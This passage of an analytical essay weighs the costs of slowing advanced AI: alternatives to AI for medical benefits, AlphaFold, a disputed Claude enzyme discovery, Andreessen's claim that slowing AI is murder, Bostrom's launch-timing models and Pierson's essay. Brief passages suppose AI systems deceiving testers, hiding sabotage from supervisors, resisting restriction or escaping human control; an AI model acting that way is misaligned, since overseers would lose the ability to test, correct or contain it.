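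Another commenter thought that Thorstad had made the hypothesis sound too surprising. The commenter argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, or humanity would not be here. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously stranger. Someone who was frozen and woke in the 41st century would be unlikely to assume that the world was still as dangerous as in the 21st. A third participant replied that many patterns, including steady growth and slow oscillation, would keep risk high for a long time, and the second commenter admitted to having overlooked oscillation. The exchange shows that the hypothesis is not absurd, but it gives no reason to think that AI would lower the risk.

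Thorstad's conditions matter more for deciding how much survival is worth than for deciding when to launch superintelligence. People are trying to reach the same future whether they launch now or next year, so its value cancels out when comparing the two dates. The timing depends on how much of the other risk AI would remove, and waiting is easier to justify if it would remove less. If superintelligence removed only a third of Ord's non-AI risk, a year's delay would have to cut AI risk by 0.03 of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

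## Whether the benefits need advanced general AI

Advanced AI is rarely the only way to achieve a promised benefit. Air filters and treaties can also lower the risk from pandemics, and ordinary research can find drugs. The better these alternatives work, the less people would lose from a slowdown in AI development.

### Three meanings of "needed"

Someone who says that curing cancer needs advanced AI could mean that without it the cure would never come, that it would come later, or that it would cost more. Suppose AI would deliver the cure in year *a*, other methods would deliver it in year *n*, and the cure saves *B* lives a year. If people delay AI by *d* years, patients get the cure from whichever route is faster, so the number of lives lost is

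B × min(d, n − a).

The table applies this to a complete cure for cancer, with *B* at ten million.

| Without advanced AI, the cure would | Deaths from a 1-year delay | Deaths from a 30-year delay | Deaths from a permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never come | 10 million | 300 million | 10 million a year, without end |
| Come five years later | 10 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Come at the same time but cost more | None directly | None directly | None directly |

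A one-year delay in developing advanced AI does the same harm whether, without AI, the cure would come five years later or never. The claim that only AI can cure cancer therefore greatly strengthens the case against a long pause but not the case against a short one. Where AI would only make the cure cheaper, delay costs money that hospitals could have spent on other patients.

AI can also be necessary for a cure without being sufficient. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, points out that the best way to study a white blood cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. Existing instruments can be fast, measure many things or keep the cell alive, but none does all three. If a cure required both an AI that would be ready in eight years and a better instrument that would take twelve, delaying the AI by four years would not delay the cure. Amodei would reply that AI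 will help to invent the instrument, in which case delaying the AI would also delay the instrument and therefore the cure.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the best example of a large scientific benefit from a narrow tool. It predicts the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many for a computer to try. Over three or four decades, biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these structures until it could predict a new protein's structure within seconds. Hassabis and Manyika recount that DeepMind then predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science in about a year and released them for free.

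AI also gave biologists new ways to search for proteins. Relatives of the CRISPR enzyme Cas13 have such different sequences that knowing one hardly helps to find another, but their shapes have changed much less. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how researchers used AI to search for them by structure.

AlphaFold changed medicine less than it changed biology. The 2020 version predicts a protein's static structure, and its successor predicts how molecules interact in pairs, but a living cell contains long cascades of interactions. Hassabis hopes to simulate a simple cell, such as yeast, and eventually a whole organism. Chemists can use a protein's structure to see where a drug might attach, but not to determine whether blocking that protein will help a patient. According to Leiden, choosing the wrong protein is the main cause of failure in drug development. AlphaFold also does not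 shorten clinical trials.

Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before applying today's AI to it: a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Weather forecasting fits well because meteorologists have decades of records and can check each forecast within days. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts ten days of global weather in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of the measures in its test. The search for new crystals also fits. Treating depression fits poorly because no program can calculate how a new drug will make a patient feel.

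Specialized models that are not superintelligent can also design molecules that work. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team created a DNA-cutting enzyme unlike any seen before. Basecamp Research's press release *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, carried by AAP, reports that 97% of the antibiotic molecules designed by its EDEN model were active against priority pathogens in the laboratory. Killing bacteria in a dish is much easier than curing an infected person.

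On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Javorsky argued that the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer "surfs a little bit" on the success of such tools. Her examples, which include software that helps surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumor, came from startups and universities. AlphaFold complicates this argument, because it came from a company whose investors were paying for AGI. Without that goal, the company might not have had the money and talent to build it. But a government or foundation could fund the next such tool without trying to build AGI.

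### Building protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The principle is useful even if every technology eventually arrives, because the order in which they arrive matters. An air filter that stops unfamiliar viruses does far more good if builders install it before a terrorist releases such a virus.

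Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea, defensive accelerationism (d/acc), in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Like other accelerationists, he thinks that technology has done enormous good and that excessive caution does great harm. But he wants people to accelerate defensive technologies in particular, such as better vaccines and air filtration, secure software, and tools that help people judge disputed information. He prefers defenses that do not put a central authority in charge, which rules out a worldwide AI police force. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if weaker measures are not enough.

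It is hard to decide which technologies are defensive. Javorsky praises AI that predicts whether a drug will be toxic, but in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed their drug-design software to favor toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. In *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, Igiogbe (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The model generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and when researchers built the most promising ones, the viruses multiplied. These viruses cannot infect people, but the same method might one day design some that can.

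Narrow tools still avoid the danger of an AI pursuing its own plans. A toxicity model has no plans and cannot deceive its operators, so it does harm only if a person misuses it. Governments can restrict access to such a model without it resisting, as a general AI might.

### A general model searches for enzymes

Most research does not begin with a clear measure of success. Scientists read widely, choose a question, design an experiment and change their plans when results are unexpected. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that AI agents differ by working with teams across the whole scientific process.

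Anthropic offered an example in September 2026. Its scientists had used about 950 Claude agents to search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In about 21 hours, the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One report described an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria, located beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that CRISPR was also first noticed as an unusual repeat.

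Generality matters here because conventional software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such software misses anomalies outside those features, while human experts would notice them but cannot read billions of sequences. An earlier search by Feng Zhang's team started from a known feature, the part of a CRISPR protein that binds to its RNA guide, according to MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*. In contrast, the company says nobody told Claude to look for repeats.

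Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had studied these enzymes, which it nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. It had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that human direction and existing knowledge played a larger part than the company implied. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

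If Mestre is right, biologists did not need an autonomous search to find this pattern. The search may have made it public sooner, which is the "later" meaning of need. Comparing 21 hours with four years would exaggerate the gain, because the Copenhagen team spent those years studying the enzymes, while the agents only flagged them. The Copenhagen work also doesn't show what science can do without general AI, since the team used Claude too.

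The finding is also far from a medical benefit. Nobody knows what the system does, and Anthropic's scientists have not shown that its enzyme is active. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out its function. People also directed the analysis that followed the search, and four of the six people who wrote the report are senior molecular biologists.

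Protein design gives better evidence for general models, because outside laboratories tested the results. Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. Testing them still required laboratory work, which usually takes weeks. Adaptyv Bio, one of the firms that did the testing, says a general model plans the campaign and specialized models help design the molecules.

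General models can also depend on much simpler tools. When researchers asked several AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, even the best were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Anthropic reports that accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the researchers gave the agents a conventional retrieval program.

All these general models already exist. If governments paused the training of stronger ones, biologists could keep using Claude to search databases and plan protein designs. A benefit counts against such a pause only if it requires abilities that current models lack. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that recent AI discoveries have mostly come in fields where people can check results quickly, such as mathematics. Where experiments are slow, a stronger model may therefore add less than AI's record in those fields suggests.

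### Saving lives without AI

Medicine can also save many lives without new AI. In 2020, British hospitals ran a simple trial called RECOVERY, which compared several COVID treatments in thousands of patients during their ordinary care. Within about 100 days, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap, decades-old steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Researchers could test treatments for other diseases in the same way if hospitals and regulators made such trials easier to run.

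Delivering existing treatments and vaccines could do even more. The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis killed 1.25 million people in 2023, although antibiotics cure most patients who receive them. It also estimates that cervical cancer killed about 350,000 women in 2022. A vaccine prevents most cases if girls receive it early enough. Most of the women who died were too old to benefit fully when regulators approved the first such vaccine in 2006, but vaccinating today's girls would prevent most cervical cancer deaths in their generation.

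Research funding is a slower route. Javorsky contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on AI and its infrastructure in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. But most of the AI money comes from investors who expect a profit, and a slowdown in AI would not automatically send it to cancer laboratories. Her stronger argument is that there are already more scientists than places for them to work, and that approvals of new treatments have stayed flat even though medical knowledge has grown rapidly. If she is right, millions of virtual scientists would face the same shortage of laboratory space.

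These alternatives save lives but do not replace every promised cure. Better vaccine delivery will not help someone with Alzheimer's. Countries can also deliver vaccines while building AI, so delaying AI could still do harm even if some alternatives are unused.

### What an AI leader could reply

An AI leader could answer that governments have had decades to deliver tuberculosis drugs and reform clinical trials. They could add that even a better alternative saves lives only if someone adopts it, and investors are already funding AI. Hassabis's doubts about collective action on climate change would apply here too. This argument is reasonable, but a new cure would also have to reach patients through the health systems that fail to deliver existing ones.

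A leader could also argue that narrow tools work only on problems that scientists already know how to pose. Hassabis thinks the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years will come from connections between fields, and he calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. Scientists cannot use a protein model to find a technique from physics that would solve a problem in immunology. This is the best argument for generality, particularly for diseases whose causes nobody understands. It supports developing AI that can do research, but it does not show that such AI must work unsupervised. R&D World reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's life sciences lead, has advised customers not to let Claude "run open-loop" without them.

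Different promised benefits can require very different AI abilities. The pairings below are judgments, and they leave out the factories, trials and political decisions that each benefit would also require.

| Promised good | Least general AI that would plausibly deliver it | Dangerous abilities that come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for diseases with a known target | Specialized models for drug design and toxicity | Designing poisons |
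| Cheaper clean energy | Specialized models for materials, weather and power grids | Few, beyond some help to people attacking a grid |
| Protection against pandemics | Specialized models for detecting pathogens and designing vaccines | Designing more dangerous viruses |
| Cures for diseases nobody understands | General research agents that direct specialized models under supervision | Planning a biological attack; hiding errors or sabotage from supervisors |
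| An end to nearly all extinction risk | Superintelligence | Overpowering governments; escaping human control |

The hardest case is a disease such as Alzheimer's. If research agents like today's can find its cause once they have better instruments, a pause in building stronger models would do patients little harm. If finding the cause takes the virtual biologist that Amodei describes, patients would need an AI that can work alone for weeks and direct a laboratory, and that AI would be much harder to supervise.

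## The argument that slowing AI costs lives

In October 2023, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay in praise of technology and free markets. He writes that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports. TechRadar reproduces a passage in which he lists causes of death he says AI could fix, including friendly fire in war. He then claims that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that blocking AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". His firm still promotes the essay, and in January 2026 it reposted a conversation about it between its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

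A critic at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. The first question is easier to answer now that biologists use general models such as Claude in their research, because slowing the development of frontier models would delay some of their future tools. The second question matters most for the charge that slowing AI is murder.

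### Killing, letting die and refusing a risk

Murder normally means killing someone deliberately and without justification. Most people think it is bad for a doctor to go home and let a patient die untreated, but less bad than murdering the patient with poison. People who slow AI do not give anyone cancer, so they are not murderers in the ordinary sense.

"Letting die" may be too mild a description, though, because a government that forbids a company to train a model stops someone else from helping. Like blocking an ambulance, that can be as bad as killing. If a ban on AI only delayed medicine, Andreessen's accusation would have some force.

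But suppose the ambulance has faulty brakes and its route runs through a crowded market. Someone who holds it back until a mechanic has checked the brakes does not murder the patient, even if the patient dies waiting. They decline to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it, most of whom are not ill. Drug regulators likewise keep new drugs off the market until trials show they are safe, and some patients the drugs would have saved die in the meantime. Critics often argue that regulators take too long, but few would call them murderers for requiring trials.

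The claim that slowing AI is murder assumes that AI poses almost no risk. If the risk is serious, slowing AI could prevent deaths. And if preventable deaths count as murder even when nobody can name the victims, so do the expected deaths from a reckless launch. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who die of all causes in a year. If a year of safety work would remove that 1% risk, launching without that work would cause more expected deaths than the delay.

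### From deaths per day to lives lost

The figure of 62 million deaths is 365 times the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom uses. A one-year slowdown in frontier AI would lead to that many deaths only if AI could prevent every death, everyone got the treatments at once, and the slowdown delayed those treatments by a full year.

The last of these conditions is easy to misjudge. A delay in AI can still delay treatments when clinical trials are slow, although many people think it would be harmless. If a drug takes a fixed eight years to get from discovery to patients, discovering it a year later means that patients get it a year later. The delay matters less when drugs are already queuing to be tested. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and AI has already produced 300 candidates. If AI produced no more for a year, the hospitals would still have plenty to test, and patients would get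 about as many new drugs as before, though the drugs might be slightly worse because a better AI could have found stronger candidates.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. It says that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks", and gives the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in safety-critical fields such as medicine, adoption lags decades behind invention. If both papers are right, medicine is closer to a queue, in which new treatments wait to be adopted, than to a fixed lag between invention and use, and a year's slowdown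 in frontier AI would delay treatment by less than a year.

Kapoor and colleagues do not conclude that governments should slow AI. In their medical example, as *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) describes it, they want to ask whether people can redesign clinical trials so that faster drug discovery helps patients. Governments could redesign trials during a slowdown. The essay by Kapoor and colleagues also announces a new research organization to study these bottlenecks, so its view of the pace is more a starting position than a finding.

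A slowdown could reduce some risks sooner than it delays cures, because slow institutions delay AI's benefits more than some of its harms. For example, a terrorist could release an AI-designed virus without the regulatory approval that a company needs to sell an AI-designed drug.

The table shows the calculation under three sets of illustrative assumptions. It covers the first ten years in which patients would have had the treatments without a delay. A one-year delay shifts the whole rollout, so those ten years include only its first nine. The loss is roughly what the treatments would have achieved in their tenth year.

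| | Generous to AI | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Share that AI's treatments could prevent | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those patients reached in the tenth year | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Delay in treatment from a one-year slowdown | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Extra deaths over the ten years | 45 million | 4.7 million | 100,000 |

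The results differ by a factor of more than 400, and no one has the evidence to choose confidently between them. The share of people reached deserves particular attention because even proven drugs, such as those for tuberculosis, do not reach everyone who needs them. If the rollout continues after the tenth year, the delay will cause further deaths.

Even the cautious estimate is 100,000 deaths, so Andreessen is probably right that people would die because of a slowdown in AI. But a slowdown could also save lives by making extinction less likely. If every death among people now living counts equally, a one-year slowdown prevents more deaths than it causes when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 180 on the generous assumptions, one in 1,700 on the middle ones, or one in 77,000 on the cautious ones.

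A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. Someone cured of cancer at 85 may die of heart failure at 88, while someone whose body stopped aging might live for centuries. This difference is central to Bostrom's version of the argument.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but people will still die if they refuse superintelligence. In reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. Surgery carries a larger risk of immediate death but could give the patient many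 healthy years.

His simplest model, as described earlier, is a choice between launching superintelligence now, which gives people 1,400 more years unless AI kills them, and never launching it, which gives them 40. Both figures are rough estimates:

1. World life expectancy is about 73 years, and the median person is a little over 30. Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 remaining years.
2. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

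Launching therefore raises life expectancy at any chance of catastrophe below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy. The speed of adoption greatly affects the count of deaths but hardly changes the result here. If treatments took 20 years after the launch to reach people, the average person would have a 61% chance of living to receive them, and launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below about 95%. A skeptic therefore has to dispute either that superintelligence would end aging or that expected years of life are the right thing to maximize.

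### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year. It works like the earlier calculation for extinction risk, except that the cost of waiting a year is each person's own 2.5% chance (one in 40) of dying of something else. If safety research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

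(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + r).

The waiting times in the table follow from this formula.

| AI risk falls each year by | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of itself | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

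This model considers only the lifespans of people alive today. A long delay is unnecessary if safety research is fast, and pointless if it is very slow. At speeds in between, the model can justify waiting nine years or more if AI starts out dangerous enough. But it also supports launching AI at risks of 19% or 32%, which few people would accept for an airplane flight.

Later versions of the model add several complications:

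- **Discounting the future.** Someone who discounts at 3% a year cares about half as much about a year of life 23 years from now as about this year. The discounted value of 1,400 years is then only about 33 years, and that of 40 years is 18. In the choice between now and never, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.
- **Better lives.** If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the same cutoff would rise to 72%. Bostrom notes that further improvements make less and less difference to the timing.
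- **Risk aversion.** Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Allowing for this makes waits somewhat longer.
- **Priority for the worst off.** Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favors an earlier launch.

Medical progress without superintelligence would lower the risk of dying while waiting for it. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today.

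### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's most elaborate models separate the time before anyone can deploy AGI from the time after. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that point, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress from then on. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months to a few years before deploying it fully.

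The length of the pause should also depend on safety tests, with developers launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one version, researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the danger by a fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

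Bostrom's advice is hard to follow because it requires a developer to stop when its product is most valuable. He would prefer that the leading company pause by giving up some of its lead, but he writes that any current lead is only a few months. A longer pause would require competitors or governments to cooperate, and he worries that government bans and international agreements could become permanent or drive AI work into secret military programs. His advice also assumes that researchers can safely study an AGI before they know whether it is safe. If it could deceive its testers or escape from the laboratory, the most dangerous moment might come before the pause.

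Bostrom acknowledges many of the model's limits. It treats the launch as a single event, assumes one decision-maker can set the date, and leaves out future generations. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections and replies

Some readers think this disclaimer does too little. Haggstrom, who has long written about AI risk, accuses Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* of setting himself up to make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. The accusation has some basis. Bostrom's abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a policymaker who reads only that might not learn how much the claim depends on ignoring future generations. Haggstrom does not dispute that an aligned superintelligence could greatly extend life, but he objects to treating people as if they cared only about their own future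 well-being.

Haggstrom also complains that the model sometimes favors launching immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe. By the formula above, this happens only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% of its current level each year. But a person who learned that AI would probably kill everyone, and that no amount of research would help, would more likely conclude that nobody should build it, because most people want their children to outlive them and many want humanity to continue.

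Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for people alive today. He argues that the effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to have a safer launch while grandchildren want their grandparents to live to see it. Replying to similar objections from readers, he said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but considers it part of a more plausible view and thinks its implications are worth working out. He added that governments usually act on even narrower concerns, since they do little for people in other countries.

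The surgical comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to the risk, but a company that launched superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including healthy children. Haggstrom wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree first, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. A slowdown has a similar problem, because nobody would ask for the consent of the patients who die waiting for a cure. But a slowdown is reversible, unlike extinction, because voters could end it if they came to regret it.

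Another reader pointed out that the simplest model gives the same score to killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, as to launching advanced AI with a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader argued that anyone who cared even slightly about the future should prefer the massacre, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue.

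That reply depends on the distinction between killing people and allowing deaths, which Andreessen ignores when he calls slowing AI murder. If the distinction matters, people who slow AI are not murderers. A company that knowingly launched a system with a high chance of killing everyone would also be doing more than allowing progress to continue.

Readers also complained that the paper treats other ways of extending life as a side case instead of estimating how likely they are. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said progress had been slow so far. This disagreement is about evidence, so better forecasts of medical progress without superintelligence could help settle it.

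### Counting future people

Much of Bostrom's case for speed comes from the person-affecting view. During a year of waiting, each living person faces a 2.5% chance of death, but on Ord's estimates the wait adds only a 0.09% chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If each year of waiting cuts AI risk by a tenth, someone who wants to maximize the life expectancy of people alive today would launch once the risk fell to 19%, while someone who wants only to maximize humanity's chance of survival would wait until it was below 1%.

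Bostrom himself made the case for patience in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. As he now summarizes it, even very long delays in technological development can be best from the impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it in expectation, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years.

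People do not have to accept this extreme result to want a longer wait. One reader considered the case where people alive today are willing to give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the purely self-interested choice is to launch after nine years, when the risk is 32%. Giving up that tenth would allow them to wait almost 22 years, when the risk would be about 16%.

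The impersonal view may not support caution if the AI systems that replaced humanity would live worthwhile lives of their own, because much less of the future's value might then be lost. Those lives would do little for the eight billion people who had been replaced. How bad a catastrophe would be therefore depends on what would follow it as well as on whose lives count.

Jones's work on growth and extinction shows that time can also change how much risk people should accept. Besides the single gamble described earlier, Jones studied a planner who can run a growth-boosting AI for as long as they like, at a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' worth of consumption, because the 10% gain in consumption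 then outweighs the 1% risk of death.

If people today value a year of life at six years' consumption, they should start the AI. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so they should eventually switch it off. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1, they should switch it off after 40 years, when the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, they should do so after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones argued in earlier work that this growing preference for safety can make it best to restrain economic growth or direct more research toward saving lives.

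### A patient who wants AI to slow down

According to Bostrom's analysis, people who are ill or likely to die soon should generally prefer an earlier launch. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, but she objects to the current pace of AI development. In her June 2026 Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. One in four carriers of her mutation gets breast cancer by the age of 40, and her mother got it at 45.

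Pierson also knows Amodei, who says superhuman AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. When she was 20, they met to talk about using AI to detect cancer, and he later advised her on entering the field. She now hopes superhuman AI will be delayed, and she hoped that GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, would disappoint.

Part of her reason is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. An AI can play endless games of chess against itself and see the result of each one, while cancer researchers have limited data and cannot ethically experiment on patients at will. Pierson adds that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than AI company leaders do. She thinks scientists have yet to make full use of existing AI, including AlphaFold and programs that match radiologists at reading many kinds of images. This supports the lower estimates of how much slowing frontier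 AI would delay treatment.

She is certain that AI will help cure cancer, and writes that she would cheer for more powerful systems if that were all they did. She objects that they will do much else, and that institutions are not ready. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, it feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. In this case, releasing a more capable model before people had agreed on how to control it did not speed up medicine.

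AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Pierson's position as being that AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the wider risks of rushing. That is compatible with Bostrom's reasoning, since he notes that people may prefer a different date because they see the risks and benefits differently or because they care about others. Pierson is at high risk of cancer but is not dying of it, and a patient with six months to live might choose differently. But her essay shows that someone can stand to gain a great deal from a cure, understand AI well, and still want advanced AI to arrive later.

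## How specific the claims are and what would count against them

Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, while Amodei expects it to do so within a decade. People will be able to agree on who was right only if Amodei has said precisely enough what would count as a cure. Most promises about AI's benefits are not that precise, though some are much more precise than others.

### A scoring rule

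One way to compare the promises is to score each on six parts. A part earns one point if the speaker states it clearly and half a point if they state it loosely.

1. A defined outcome: two strangers would look up the same measure, such as cancer deaths. "Fixing the climate" earns half a point, because it could refer to emissions or to temperatures.
2. A threshold: the speaker says how much must change. "Most cancers" earns half.
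3. A date: listeners can work out the last day on which the promise could come true. "A decade or so" earns half.
4. A stated probability: the speaker gives a number. Saying flatly that something will happen earns half, and "may", "could" or "I hope" earns nothing.
5. Stated conditions: the speaker says what has to happen first, clearly enough for an outsider to check. A specific but loosely described condition earns half, and a general "if we do this right" earns nothing.
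6. A mechanism: the speaker explains how AI would produce the outcome. A partial explanation earns half.

A promise can fail only if it specifies an outcome, a threshold and a date. The stated probability determines how much a failure should count against the speaker. If ten leaders each say that AI "could" achieve something by 2036 and none of it happens, none of them was strictly wrong. If each had instead given a 70% chance, and the ten predictions were independent, their forecasts would have implied about a six-in-a-million chance of all ten failing, and listeners would have good reason to distrust the next forecast. Stating the conditions a promise depends on shows when a failure is excusable, and explaining how AI would produce the outcome lets people check the reasoning before the date arrives.

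Several promises in the table below are already familiar. Altman made a narrower one in October 2026, when he said he hopes AI will identify a candidate treatment for a major disease in the next couple of years, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026). Musk has suggested that everyone could eventually get medical care as good as the US president's, Shrivastav reports. The futurist Peter Diamandis expects AI and other technologies to bring "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year, some time after 2030, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, forecasts significant progress in curing disease within 12 to 18 months, the same article reports.

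Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, has said that AI may help humanity beat cancer within our generation's lifetime, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). For comparison, the table includes one politician, US energy secretary Chris Wright, who said that two new government supercomputers could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" in five to eight years (Fortune, 2025).

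| Speaker and date | Promise | Outcome | Threshold | Date | Probability | Conditions | Mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Cancer cases and deaths down 95% or more, 5–10 years after powerful AI | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 4 |
| Diamandis, 2025 | Longevity escape velocity after 2030 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | End of disease, "maybe" in a decade or so | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
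| Wright, October 2025 | Most cancers manageable in 5–8 years | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Altman, October 2026 | A candidate treatment for a major disease in a couple of years | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four diseases "relics of the past" in less than a decade | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2½ |
| Altman, September 2024 | "Fixing the climate", eventually | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
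| Musk, reported November 2026 | President-level medical care for everyone, eventually | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Brockman, November 2026 | Significant strides in 12–18 months | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
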